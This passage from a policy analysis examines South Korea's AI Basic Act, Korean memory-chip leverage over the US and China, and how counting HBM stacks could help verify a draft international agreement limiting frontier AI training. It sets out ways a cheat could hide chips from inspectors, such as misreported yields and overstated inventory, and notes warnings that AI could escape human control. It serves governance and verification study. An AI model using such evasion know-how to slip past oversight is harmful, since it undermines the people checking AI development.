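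The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised to enforce it flexibly, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. Amazon's cloud division has since praised that approach, describing the law as a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Flexible enforcement has made the rules easier to live with but has not made them clearer. In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear which company owed which duty, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang added that people harmed by AI agents had too few ways to get redress.

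Civil society groups think the Act demands too little. APC (2025), an international digital rights network, criticises its lack of banned uses, narrow high-impact category, weak penalties, poor remedies and defence exemption. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that critics of the draft decree called it "effectively unregulated".

Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy science minister, has replied that the Act is a starting point, meant to let people use AI with trust rather than to stop its development. Park defends light general rules differently, arguing that most harm from AI resembles harm that already occurs in medicine, hiring or transport, so the regulators of those fields can deal with it better. This argument works well for a hiring tool but poorly for a frontier model, whose risks may not fall under any existing regulator.

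American trade officials have focused on the burden of compliance. The International Trade Administration tells companies to address the Act's requirements before launching a product in Korea, and to prepare Korean-language notices and a local contact where required. It also calls the rules flexible and Korea an attractive market, so its advice is closer to a warning than an objection. The science ministry addresses the burden through its policy of "minimum regulation", the grace period and a help desk.

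A stricter frontier rule could cause a trade dispute with the United States. In a joint statement with Washington in November 2025, Seoul promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. If only American models exceed the threshold, Washington could argue that the rule discriminates in practice. Seoul could reply that the same threshold applies to Korean developers, but that defence would be much weaker for a law that withheld memory from American companies.

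### The Seoul pledges and the safety institute

South Korea's most demanding contribution to AI safety is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 16 companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu, Samsung and Naver, and Nvidia joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below them.

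Each company chooses its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise. Samsung signed as an AI developer, so its pledge covers its own models but not what its memory customers build. SK Hynix did not sign. The Korean government later put part of the pledge into law through the AI Basic Act, which requires only risk management and reporting and leaves out the promise to stop. Park describes the Act's frontier duties as following the declarations from the Seoul summit and the earlier British one.

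The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for companies rather than a regulator. The Act gives it a legal basis, and the ministry had it draft the frontier safety guidelines. It can develop tests and advise the ministry, but it cannot block a model on its own.

### Military AI and the United Nations

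Internationally, South Korea has been most active on military AI. It co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in February 2023, and hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action". It calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is not binding.

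South Korea and the Netherlands then sponsored a resolution on military AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Such resolutions do not bind states either, and President Lee's call for "responsible use" in the Security Council in 2025 created no obligation. For years, South Korea was also among the countries that considered a treaty on autonomous weapons premature.

This caution has a military reason. South Korea faces North Korea with a shrinking number of young people to conscript, so it has much to gain from military automation. The government's AI action plan for 2026–2028 lists building a strong defence with AI among its 12 priorities. A government that wants to keep its military options open will probably prefer principles to enforceable rules.

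### Would Seoul support binding limits?

In autumn 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies warned that AI could escape human control, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected a slowdown. Bae argued that moderating the pace is a different matter for a country that is catching up than for one that leads, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. Bae also wanted "brakes" that work against the risks.

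The presidential council took the same position at a seminar on 1 October, proposing that Korea build its own frontier models while strengthening verification and control (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, argued that the country should acquire self-improving AI first and consider slowing down afterwards, iNews24 reported. At the same seminar, Choi Dae-seon, director of an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, warned that neither the high-impact category nor the computing threshold was enough to manage frontier risks.

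Bae and Kim objected mainly to Korea slowing down alone. But under a worldwide cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Korean developers could keep growing for some time while their American rivals had to stop making larger training runs. Korea might therefore gain as an AI developer even as it lost memory sales. The Korean government could plausibly accept such a cap if the United States and China had already agreed to it, but its record gives little reason to expect it to demand one.

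That could change if a serious accident made the risks more concrete, or if the government reached a different conclusion in its planning. In November the presidential council created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

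## What the United States and China could do in return

Even a South Korean government that wanted limits on AI would have to withstand the response from the countries it was trying to limit. Withstanding escalation is one of Rogers's three conditions for leverage, and the one Korea looks least able to meet. Samsung and SK Hynix also use American equipment to make much of their ordinary memory in China, where Beijing controls the sites and Washington controls much of what the companies may install.

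### Korean plants in China

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 30% in 2025; about 40% in a report of October 2026 |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 35% in 2025 |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, through its subsidiary Solidigm | NAND | 37% in 2025 |

NAND memory keeps data when the power is off, and phones and data centres use it for storage. The 2025 shares come from Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*, and the newer share for Xi'an comes from 권 (2026), *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*. The companies make their HBM in Korea, so losing these plants would not directly stop HBM production. But it would take away much of the ordinary memory that the two firms would rely on for income if they stopped selling HBM.

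SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi matters most. If it still makes 35% of the company's DRAM, it processes about 210,000 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the combined capacity of the world's four largest DRAM makers. Closing it would make the shortage much worse everywhere, including for Chinese phone and server companies.

When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted the Korean plants for a year. In October 2023 it extended their status as "validated end users" (Federal Register, *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Suppliers could then ship most American tools to the plants indefinitely without a licence. According to Oxford Analytica, Seoul had argued that China could already make such chips, so the plants posed no new security risk. The Biden administration also wanted to reward the companies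 for investing in the United States.

The Trump administration announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end this arrangement. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that no American-owned plant had the same privilege. The bureau said it would license equipment to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. The formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December, and the bureau expected it to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year. SK Hynix's shares fell 4% on the first trading day after the announcement. An analyst quoted in Daily Sabah's *Samsung, SK Hynix shares fall as US makes China production harder* expected little harm in the short run, because the firms had planned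 their new production lines mainly in Korea.

Washington then issued licences for 2026 alone, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the licences limit the quantity of equipment and that the companies have to negotiate again for 2027. Under the old status, Washington had to make a public decision to cut the plants off, but now it only has to let a licence lapse.

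In practice the policy has been looser than it sounds. 권, citing Reuters, reports that Samsung is converting Xi'an from NAND with about 200 layers of storage cells to 286 layers, and that SK Hynix has approval to make NAND with up to 240 layers at Dalian, up from 192. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the US government had licensed. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. They are also testing Chinese tools in case Washington tightens its rules on sales and servicing. The Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (August 2026) reports that Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than Western equipment.

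### The plant that New York lost

In 2026 SK Hynix tried to trade investment in the United States for permission to expand in China. Its subsidiary Solidigm proposed to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. In return, it wanted licences to install American tools in an empty cleanroom in Dalian, because revenue from the extra production would help pay for the New York plants.

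AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes the talks. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, the export-control official, in late August. A person familiar with the meeting said both officials seemed eager to make the deal work. Nearly ten meetings with the department followed. SK Hynix argued that filling an existing room was not the same as building a new plant, but Kessler still opposed sending tools that would add capacity. The Treasury, which would have had to waive separate limits on investment in China, waited for the Commerce Department to decide.

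SK Hynix told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The Commerce Department had neither issued nor formally refused the licences, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the month. A slowdown in the NAND market also contributed, according to a source cited in The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027.

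Washington was evidently willing to risk losing a very large Korean investment rather than loosen its controls on China. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that this approach burdens the companies whose cooperation the United States needs. That is true, but the need for cooperation did not give SK Hynix enough bargaining power to get the licences. The case is weaker evidence of how Washington would respond to a threat over HBM, because HBM is much harder to replace than NAND. Prices were also falling, so SK Hynix may have had its own reasons to walk away.

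### Tariffs

The Trump administration has used the threat of chip tariffs mainly to get companies to build factories in America. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets a president tax imports on national security grounds, and Trump used it in January 2026 to tax some advanced chips. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Taiwan agreed that month that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and those expanding production there would pay lower chip tariffs or none. Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or pay a 100% tariff.

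Pressure on Samsung and SK Hynix to expand investment in the United States returned in July, less than two weeks after President Lee announced that the two companies would build new factories in Korea (Lee, *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*, 2026). In September, Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs and others should expect them (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The Korean presidential office replied that nothing was final (The Korea Times, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks*, 2026).

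A second dispute began in November, when the US Trade Representative accused Korea of subsidising overcapacity. Its main example was the planned chip cluster in the south-west, where Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won. It proposed a 15% tariff on Korean goods, which could rise to 25% if talks failed. President Lee replied that the world had too few chips (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

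The proposal left out memory chips along with all other goods already under Section 232, including cars and steel, according to 안 (November 2026) in Electronic Times. This explains the omission more simply than the idea that the shortage protects Korea. Washington can therefore still tax memory under that law.

If Korea imposed an embargo, it would make more sense for the United States to tax Korea's other exports than its chips. Washington cannot tax HBM that Korea refuses to sell, and during a shortage American buyers would probably pay most of the cost of a tariff on ordinary memory. Korea sold about $128 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so raising tariffs on all of them by ten percentage points would come to about $13 billion a year. That is a tenth of what Samsung and SK Hynix took in from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Korea could afford the tariffs while the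 boom lasts, though the dispute over memory would hurt its carmakers and their workers.

### Tools, software and base dies

Washington could do more damage by restricting the supplies that memory makers need. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Memory designers rely on software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. Memory factories also depend on ASML's lithography machines and on Japanese wafers, chemicals and grinding machines.

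SK Hynix has a further weakness in HBM4 because it buys the base die from TSMC in Taiwan, while Samsung makes its own. TSMC also depends on American technology, so Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to stop those deliveries. SK Hynix would have to stop making HBM4 once it ran out of base dies, but Samsung could continue.

But if Seoul had already stopped exporting HBM, losing the base dies would do it little harm until it wanted to resume exports. A ban on tools, spare parts and servicing would do more harm, because it would also affect ordinary memory.

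A ban of that kind would work slowly, because a memory maker can keep running the machines it has and look for other suppliers. In late 2022 the United States largely cut off the Chinese NAND maker YMTC from American equipment, but YMTC still grew. It had 38.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% the year before, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that 권 cites. Samsung and SK Hynix would probably last at least as long, but they lead because they move to each new generation early. After a year without the newest tools, they could fall behind Micron in HBM, where customers pay for speed.

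### The alliance

About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and the United States has promised to defend the country with nuclear weapons if necessary. Either government can end the 1953 defence treaty with a year's notice. An American president could do harm much sooner by withdrawing some troops, cancelling exercises or casting doubt on the nuclear promise. South Korea also needs American help to fuel the nuclear-powered submarines it wants to build, which the United States endorsed in November 2025.

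Memory profits would help with only part of this problem. South Korea is due to pay about 1.5 trillion won ($1.1 billion) towards the cost of the American forces in 2026. Trump has said it should pay $10 billion a year, which it could now afford. But no other ally could replace the American nuclear guarantee, and South Korea would risk sanctions if it tried to build its own nuclear weapons.

The United States also has reasons for restraint. Its bases in South Korea are close to China, and Congress has restricted troop cuts, so a full withdrawal over memory chips seems unlikely. Milder pressure may be enough. In August 2019, during a dispute with Japan, South Korea announced that it would leave an intelligence-sharing agreement between the two countries. American officials objected strongly, and in November South Korea backed down hours before the agreement was due to expire.

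### What China buys, supplies and could close

According to Oxford Analytica, SK Hynix's sales in China rose 64% in 2024 to more than 13 trillion won, about a fifth of the company's revenue. Samsung's sales there, including phones and televisions, were 64.9 trillion won, slightly more than in the United States. In a shortage, the two firms could sell much of the memory they now sell in China to other buyers. They would have more trouble finding buyers for NAND, because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders and YMTC is taking market share from both firms.

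China also dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals that chip factories need in small amounts. Cerium compounds polish wafers, yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines, and many tools have motors that use rare-earth magnets. South Korea gets most of its magnets from China. In October 2025, China announced that foreign companies would need its approval to use Chinese rare earths in making certain chips, including memory with 256 or more layers. The rule would cover Samsung's 286-layer NAND. China suspended it for a year in November, as part of a truce with the United States.

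Beijing could also stop Samsung and SK Hynix from exporting memory from their plants in China, while letting Chinese customers continue to buy it. It blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant in autumn 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the company, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands that packages most of its chips in China. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries were running short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

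So far in 2026, Beijing has mostly tried persuasion. After the Dalian dispute became public, the state-run newspaper Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. According to Lee, it said Washington was "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". Later in November, Global Times' *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026) presented upgrades at Korean plants in China as the quickest way to relieve the memory shortage, since a new factory takes three to five years. It cited Samsung's reported plan to raise output at its second Xi'an plant from about 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year. Beijing has an interest in such upgrades because they give it memory, jobs and a continued hold over the companies.

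### THAAD: a costly punishment that spared chips

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory. China never announced sanctions, but in March 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Chinese visitors fell from 8.1 million in 2016 to 4.2 million in 2017. Citing fire safety, officials closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the group that had provided land for the system. Hyundai and Kia's car sales in China fell by more than a third.

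The Bank of Korea estimated that China's retaliation reduced South Korea's economic growth in 2017 by 0.4 percentage points. Yet Korean exports to China rose by about 14% that year, led by memory chips, which Chinese manufacturers needed. Beijing punished only Korean businesses that Chinese customers could easily replace.

The worst of the pressure lasted less than a year. In October 2017 China and South Korea agreed to restore relations. Seoul kept the missile battery but made a partial concession, saying it would not add more, join an American missile-defence network or form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. Some damage lasted much longer. Lotte gave up its Chinese supermarkets in 2018, and China did not fully lift its ban on group tours until August 2023. The companies adapted mainly by leaving China or investing elsewhere, which reduced their exposure to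 the next dispute.

China may not spare chips the next time it retaliates against South Korea. In 2017 South Korea was still selling China all the memory it wanted. If Seoul stopped the sales, Beijing would have less reason to protect the trade.

### Japan's restrictions of 2019

Japan tried something closer to a memory embargo. In July 2019, amid a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies during colonial rule, it tightened export licensing for three materials:

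- hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers
- photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits
- fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays.

Exporters had to apply for each shipment, and approval could take up to 90 days. Japan supplied over 90% of some of these materials, so Korean chipmakers feared that production would stop. They kept producing by drawing on stocks, buying from other countries and obtaining some Japanese licences within weeks.

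The Korean company Soulbrain was ready to mass-produce very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride by January 2020. Japan's share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to 8% in 2022, according to Korean trade statistics. But its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93% to 77%, because photoresist is much harder to copy. HBM is probably closer to photoresist in how hard it is to copy, though Micron is already a qualified supplier.

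Japan gained little from the restrictions. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and the number of Korean visitors to Japan fell by a quarter in 2019. South Korea did not offer a settlement until March 2023, under a new president who wanted better relations for other reasons. Japan then lifted the restrictions, but its hydrogen fluoride makers had already lost much of their Korean business.

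The two cases suggest that economic coercion, if it works at all, has most of its political effect in the first year. Targeted countries start replacing the easier products within months, but can depend on the original supplier for the difficult ones for years. This is mildly encouraging for Korea as a possible target, but discouraging if it wants to coerce others. Japan had a near-monopoly in photoresist and still could not get the policy it wanted. However, it never stopped supplies completely, so the case does not show what a full embargo would have achieved.

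### Helium

In March 2026 the war in the Gulf stopped gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar. Producers there separate helium from the natural gas, and the site supplied roughly 30% of the world's helium. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers during etching and have no good substitute for many of its uses. South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Companies cannot store liquid helium for long because it slowly boils away.

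The memory industry kept running through the helium shortage, and DRAM makers shipped slightly more bits in the third quarter than in the second. Still, a war in which Korea had no part threatened the supply of a gas used to make almost everything its chip factories produce. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, so replacing Qatari supplies can increase Korea's dependence on Washington. A Korean government planning to withhold memory would need to stockpile helium and other materials first, which might warn others of its plans.

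### Refusing one power, or both

| Whom Korea refuses | Likely response | Where Korea could find help | Could Korea bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pressure on Korean plants, consumer goods and rare-earth supplies | United States | Probably, for a year or two |
| United States | Tariffs, limits on tools and doubts about the alliance | Very little | Probably not for more than a few months |
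| Both, under an agreement they have accepted | Little, unless one of them breaks the agreement | Other members | Yes, if members share the lost income |
| Both, under an agreement of middle powers alone | Retaliation from both | Other members | Only with very strong support |

If South Korea refused to sell HBM to China, it would add little to the existing American ban. When Washington imposed that ban in December 2024, Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It aimed the measure at Washington, although South Korea made most of the memory. Seoul could not count on being spared again if it acted on its own, or if it also withheld ordinary memory.

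Losing the Wuxi plant would probably be the largest cost. SK Hynix earned about $57 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, and Wuxi's 35% share of that would be about $20 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because prices would rise for the memory SK Hynix still made in Korea. The company could survive this loss in 2026, but surviving it during a glut would be much harder.

Refusing the United States would be far more dangerous, mainly because China could not replace it. American law bars Korean firms from selling advanced HBM to China, and Beijing would not protect South Korea from the North. Washington might back down first, because a halt in memory supplies would begin to reduce accelerator production within months. But Korean investors, voters and generals would have to accept enormous risks in the meantime.

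If both powers had agreed to limits, neither would have much reason to punish Korea for enforcing them. The two companies would lose some HBM sales but could sell other memory instead. The risk of punishment would be greater if one power broke the agreement and Korea had to stop supplying it. Korea would find it much easier to cut off China than the United States, so China might doubt from the start that Korea would enforce the rules equally.

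## What memory could contribute to an agreement on AI

If the United States and China both wanted to limit frontier AI, South Korea would not have to coerce either of them, and its memory could help enforce the limits. Members of an agreement could withhold memory from countries that broke the rules, cap memory production, or count the memory stacks to check how many accelerators exist. Withholding memory requires export controls, while a cap would cost the memory makers sales. A count would cost them little revenue, but they would have to show inspectors production records they normally keep secret.

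### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The draft limits the number of operations used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

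| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |

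The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in Korea's AI Basic Act. It is also lower than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that MIRI gives for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so developers would have to train smaller models than they already do.

If a group of AI chips has more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, members would have to keep it at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

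The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes matters most for chips with slow processors. Two of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators exceed the limit on computing power, but it takes five to exceed the memory limit. Nine of Huawei's 144-gigabyte 950DT chips exceed the memory limit, but it takes about 32 to exceed the limit on computing power.

Inspectors would also follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. The draft lists HBM manufacture among the stages they would monitor, and its notes suggest starting with the factories that make HBM and processors. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output.

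A council of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus. It might later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". South Korea could claim a seat based on its leverage, but it would have to negotiate for one. The council could also let other countries join its discussions without voting rights. The notes discuss how to include Taiwan because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. The notes on chip production describe memory only as dominated by two or three companies, without naming them or South Korea.

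South Korea would have strong reasons to want a vote. Under the draft, the council must agree unanimously before any member can buy equipment for making AI chips, even from another member. The draft treats HBM production as part of AI chip production, so Samsung and SK Hynix would probably need American and Chinese consent to buy new machines. A country that left the agreement would also have to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment. For South Korea this could include the equipment in its memory factories, so its bargaining power would be greatest before it joined.

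### Withholding memory from violators

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell those countries any other chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better. Modern DRAM would probably fall under this rule. The Korean firms could therefore lose sales of HBM and also of ordinary memory, which the present American ban on HBM sales to China does not cover.

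Withholding memory would work best against a country that had few accelerators and was trying to acquire more, and would do little to stop one that already had many. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in little more than a day. Even 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take only about four months, so a violator could finish before a halt in memory shipments had much effect. MIRI's draft therefore also lets members use sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

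### Capping production

The draft would let the council cap the number of AI chips made each year. Members could replace old chips and expand a little, but could not build up a stock that would let them race ahead if they left the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements and found that six would track chip production but only two would cap it.

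By a rough calculation, a cap would cut memory makers' HBM sales by at least a third by volume. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each lasted five years, owners would need about 4 million replacements a year, which would use 32 million HBM stacks at eight per accelerator. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, which would use about 47 million stacks. Sales would fall much further if the council wanted to hold total computing power steady, because one new accelerator can replace several old ones.

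The council could enforce a cap by limiting HBM, since so few companies make it. But designers could put fewer stacks in each accelerator, or use ordinary memory as Huawei apparently does in the 950PR, so the council would need to limit processors as well. Inspectors would also have to watch the stacking lines, because the same factories can switch wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

That ability to switch would reduce the cost to Samsung and SK Hynix, at least during a shortage. Dividing the quota could cause more trouble. Both founding members of the council have their own memory makers, Micron in the United States and CXMT in China. Without a vote, South Korea would be letting the governments of two competing companies' home countries decide how much it could make of one of its main exports.

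### Counting the missing stacks

Suppose memory makers produce 10 million stacks in a year, and inspectors can trace 99% of them to known accelerators. The remaining 1% is 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. If these were as fast as H100s and ran at half their peak speed, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a day. If they were as fast as Rubins, they would need about two and a half hours.

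Real output is much larger. If Nvidia's accelerators use 47 million stacks in 2026, a 1% gap in those stacks alone would be enough for 59,000 accelerators.

The calculation can also start from the training run someone wants to hide. The table assumes a year-long run on accelerators as fast as H100s, again with eight stacks each and running at half their peak speed.

| Operations in the secret run | Accelerators needed | Stacks needed | Share of 10 million stacks |
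|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | 256 | 0.003% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | 25,600 | 0.3% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 32,000 | 256,000 | 2.6% |

A count accurate to within 1% could therefore expose a secret run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but could easily miss one of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would be far too coarse to enforce MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden project using Rubins would need only about a ninth as many stacks.

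Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency therefore supplements measurements with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures MIRI quotes. MIRI's draft would similarly combine chip tracking with inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.

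### Scrap, stocks and old accelerators

A count of memory would contain errors even if nobody cheated, and a cheat could use each source of error to hide stacks. One source is stacks that fail in production. A maker with a yield of 70% has to start about 14.3 million stacks to get 10 million good ones. If it reported a yield of 69.3%, it could write off 100,000 good stacks as scrap. Yield could easily vary by more than that 0.7-point difference in normal production.

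More stacks are lost at the packaging plant, where one fault can ruin a whole accelerator. MIRI's draft would have inspectors count a broken AI chip as a working one until they had certified its destruction. It would also ban the sale of salvaged parts without permission. Inspectors would need to treat failed stacks the same way, which would mean watching the makers destroy several million of them a year.

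The US licence exception for older HBM already requires a simple version of this count, with a tolerance of 1%. That may be reasonable for old memory sold to a few approved buyers, but an international agreement covering all HBM would need a much smaller tolerance.

Inventory also complicates the count. If buyers hold two months' supply, about 1.7 million of the 10 million stacks are in warehouses or in transit at any moment. Someone could hide the loss of 100,000 stacks by overstating that inventory by 6%. Inspectors could prevent this by giving every stack a serial number that the finished accelerator could report. They would then know which stacks were missing and could trace any that later turned up in a secret data centre.

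Serial numbers on new memory would not help with accelerators that already exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are 360 times as many as the 12,500 accelerators in the example. Many probably belong to ordinary companies, but a large hidden stock could be among them. China's stockpile of loose Samsung memory also predates any count.

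Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden existing chips the weakest point of enforcement. Inspectors can follow new production at a few factories, but finding existing chips gets harder as the number needed for a dangerous training run falls. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings.

### Memory, processors or packaging?

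Researchers mostly recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, which would be hard to find, while the supply chain for AI chips is narrow and easier to watch. Inspectors could count chips at three main points along that chain.

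| Where to count | Main companies | What the count shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with CXMT growing | How many accelerators with HBM are possible | The number of stacks per accelerator varies, and some accelerators use no HBM |
| Processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | How much computing power is possible | Some accelerators use several processor dies, and many dies fail |
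| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | How many accelerators come out | Parts can disappear before they arrive |

The 90% figure comes from the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If inspectors could watch only one stage, packaging would be the best choice, because the accelerator is nearly complete and they can record its memory and processor together. Processor production would be the next best, since inspectors enforcing a limit on computing power mainly need to know how fast the chips are.

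Memory would be most useful as a check on the other two counts. Suppose TSMC's records show a million accelerators with eight stacks each, but Korean makers sent it 8.4 million stacks. Even after allowing for inventory and failures, inspectors would have reason to ask what happened to the other 400,000. To hide accelerators, someone would have to falsify records in both Taiwan and Korea, at companies that are partly competitors. This check would not work for accelerators made entirely in China, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

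The count would put commercial secrets at risk. Yields reveal a company's costs and how soon it can supply a new product. SK Hynix and Samsung would not want American or Chinese inspectors to learn their yields, because those inspectors' governments support Micron and CXMT. A neutral team could check the detailed records and report only the totals, but the United States and China would have to trust it.

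### What a count of memory cannot show

A stack of HBM works the same way whether the accelerator is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need other methods to find out what an accelerator is being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe one based on accounting. The owner of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check samples by rerunning some of the work, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned training run.

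Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering a question requires sending only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still run models for customers but could not be used efficiently in a larger training run.

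Newer research tries to check a chip's work from the outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the connection between a data centre's AI clusters and the outside world.

Memory could also help to show how chips are used. The *Fingerprinting* paper mentions earlier proposals for small HBM-based chips that would monitor traffic between memory and processor. If makers built such a monitor into the base die, which already manages that traffic, Samsung and SK Hynix would become suppliers of verification equipment. MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict chips' memory bandwidth to help separate permitted work from training.

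*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop monitoring hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely. Chip production may be less concentrated by then. Counting memory could start much sooner, because it requires inspectors and records rather than new chips.

Counting hardware cannot show improvements in algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today could be matched with only 10<sup>22</sup> after a little over four years. The draft would not require anyone to report a run below 10<sup>22</sup> operations. MIRI therefore also wants to ban some AI research and let officials lower the thresholds. Governments would have to enforce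 a research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and Korean memory would not help with any of these.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

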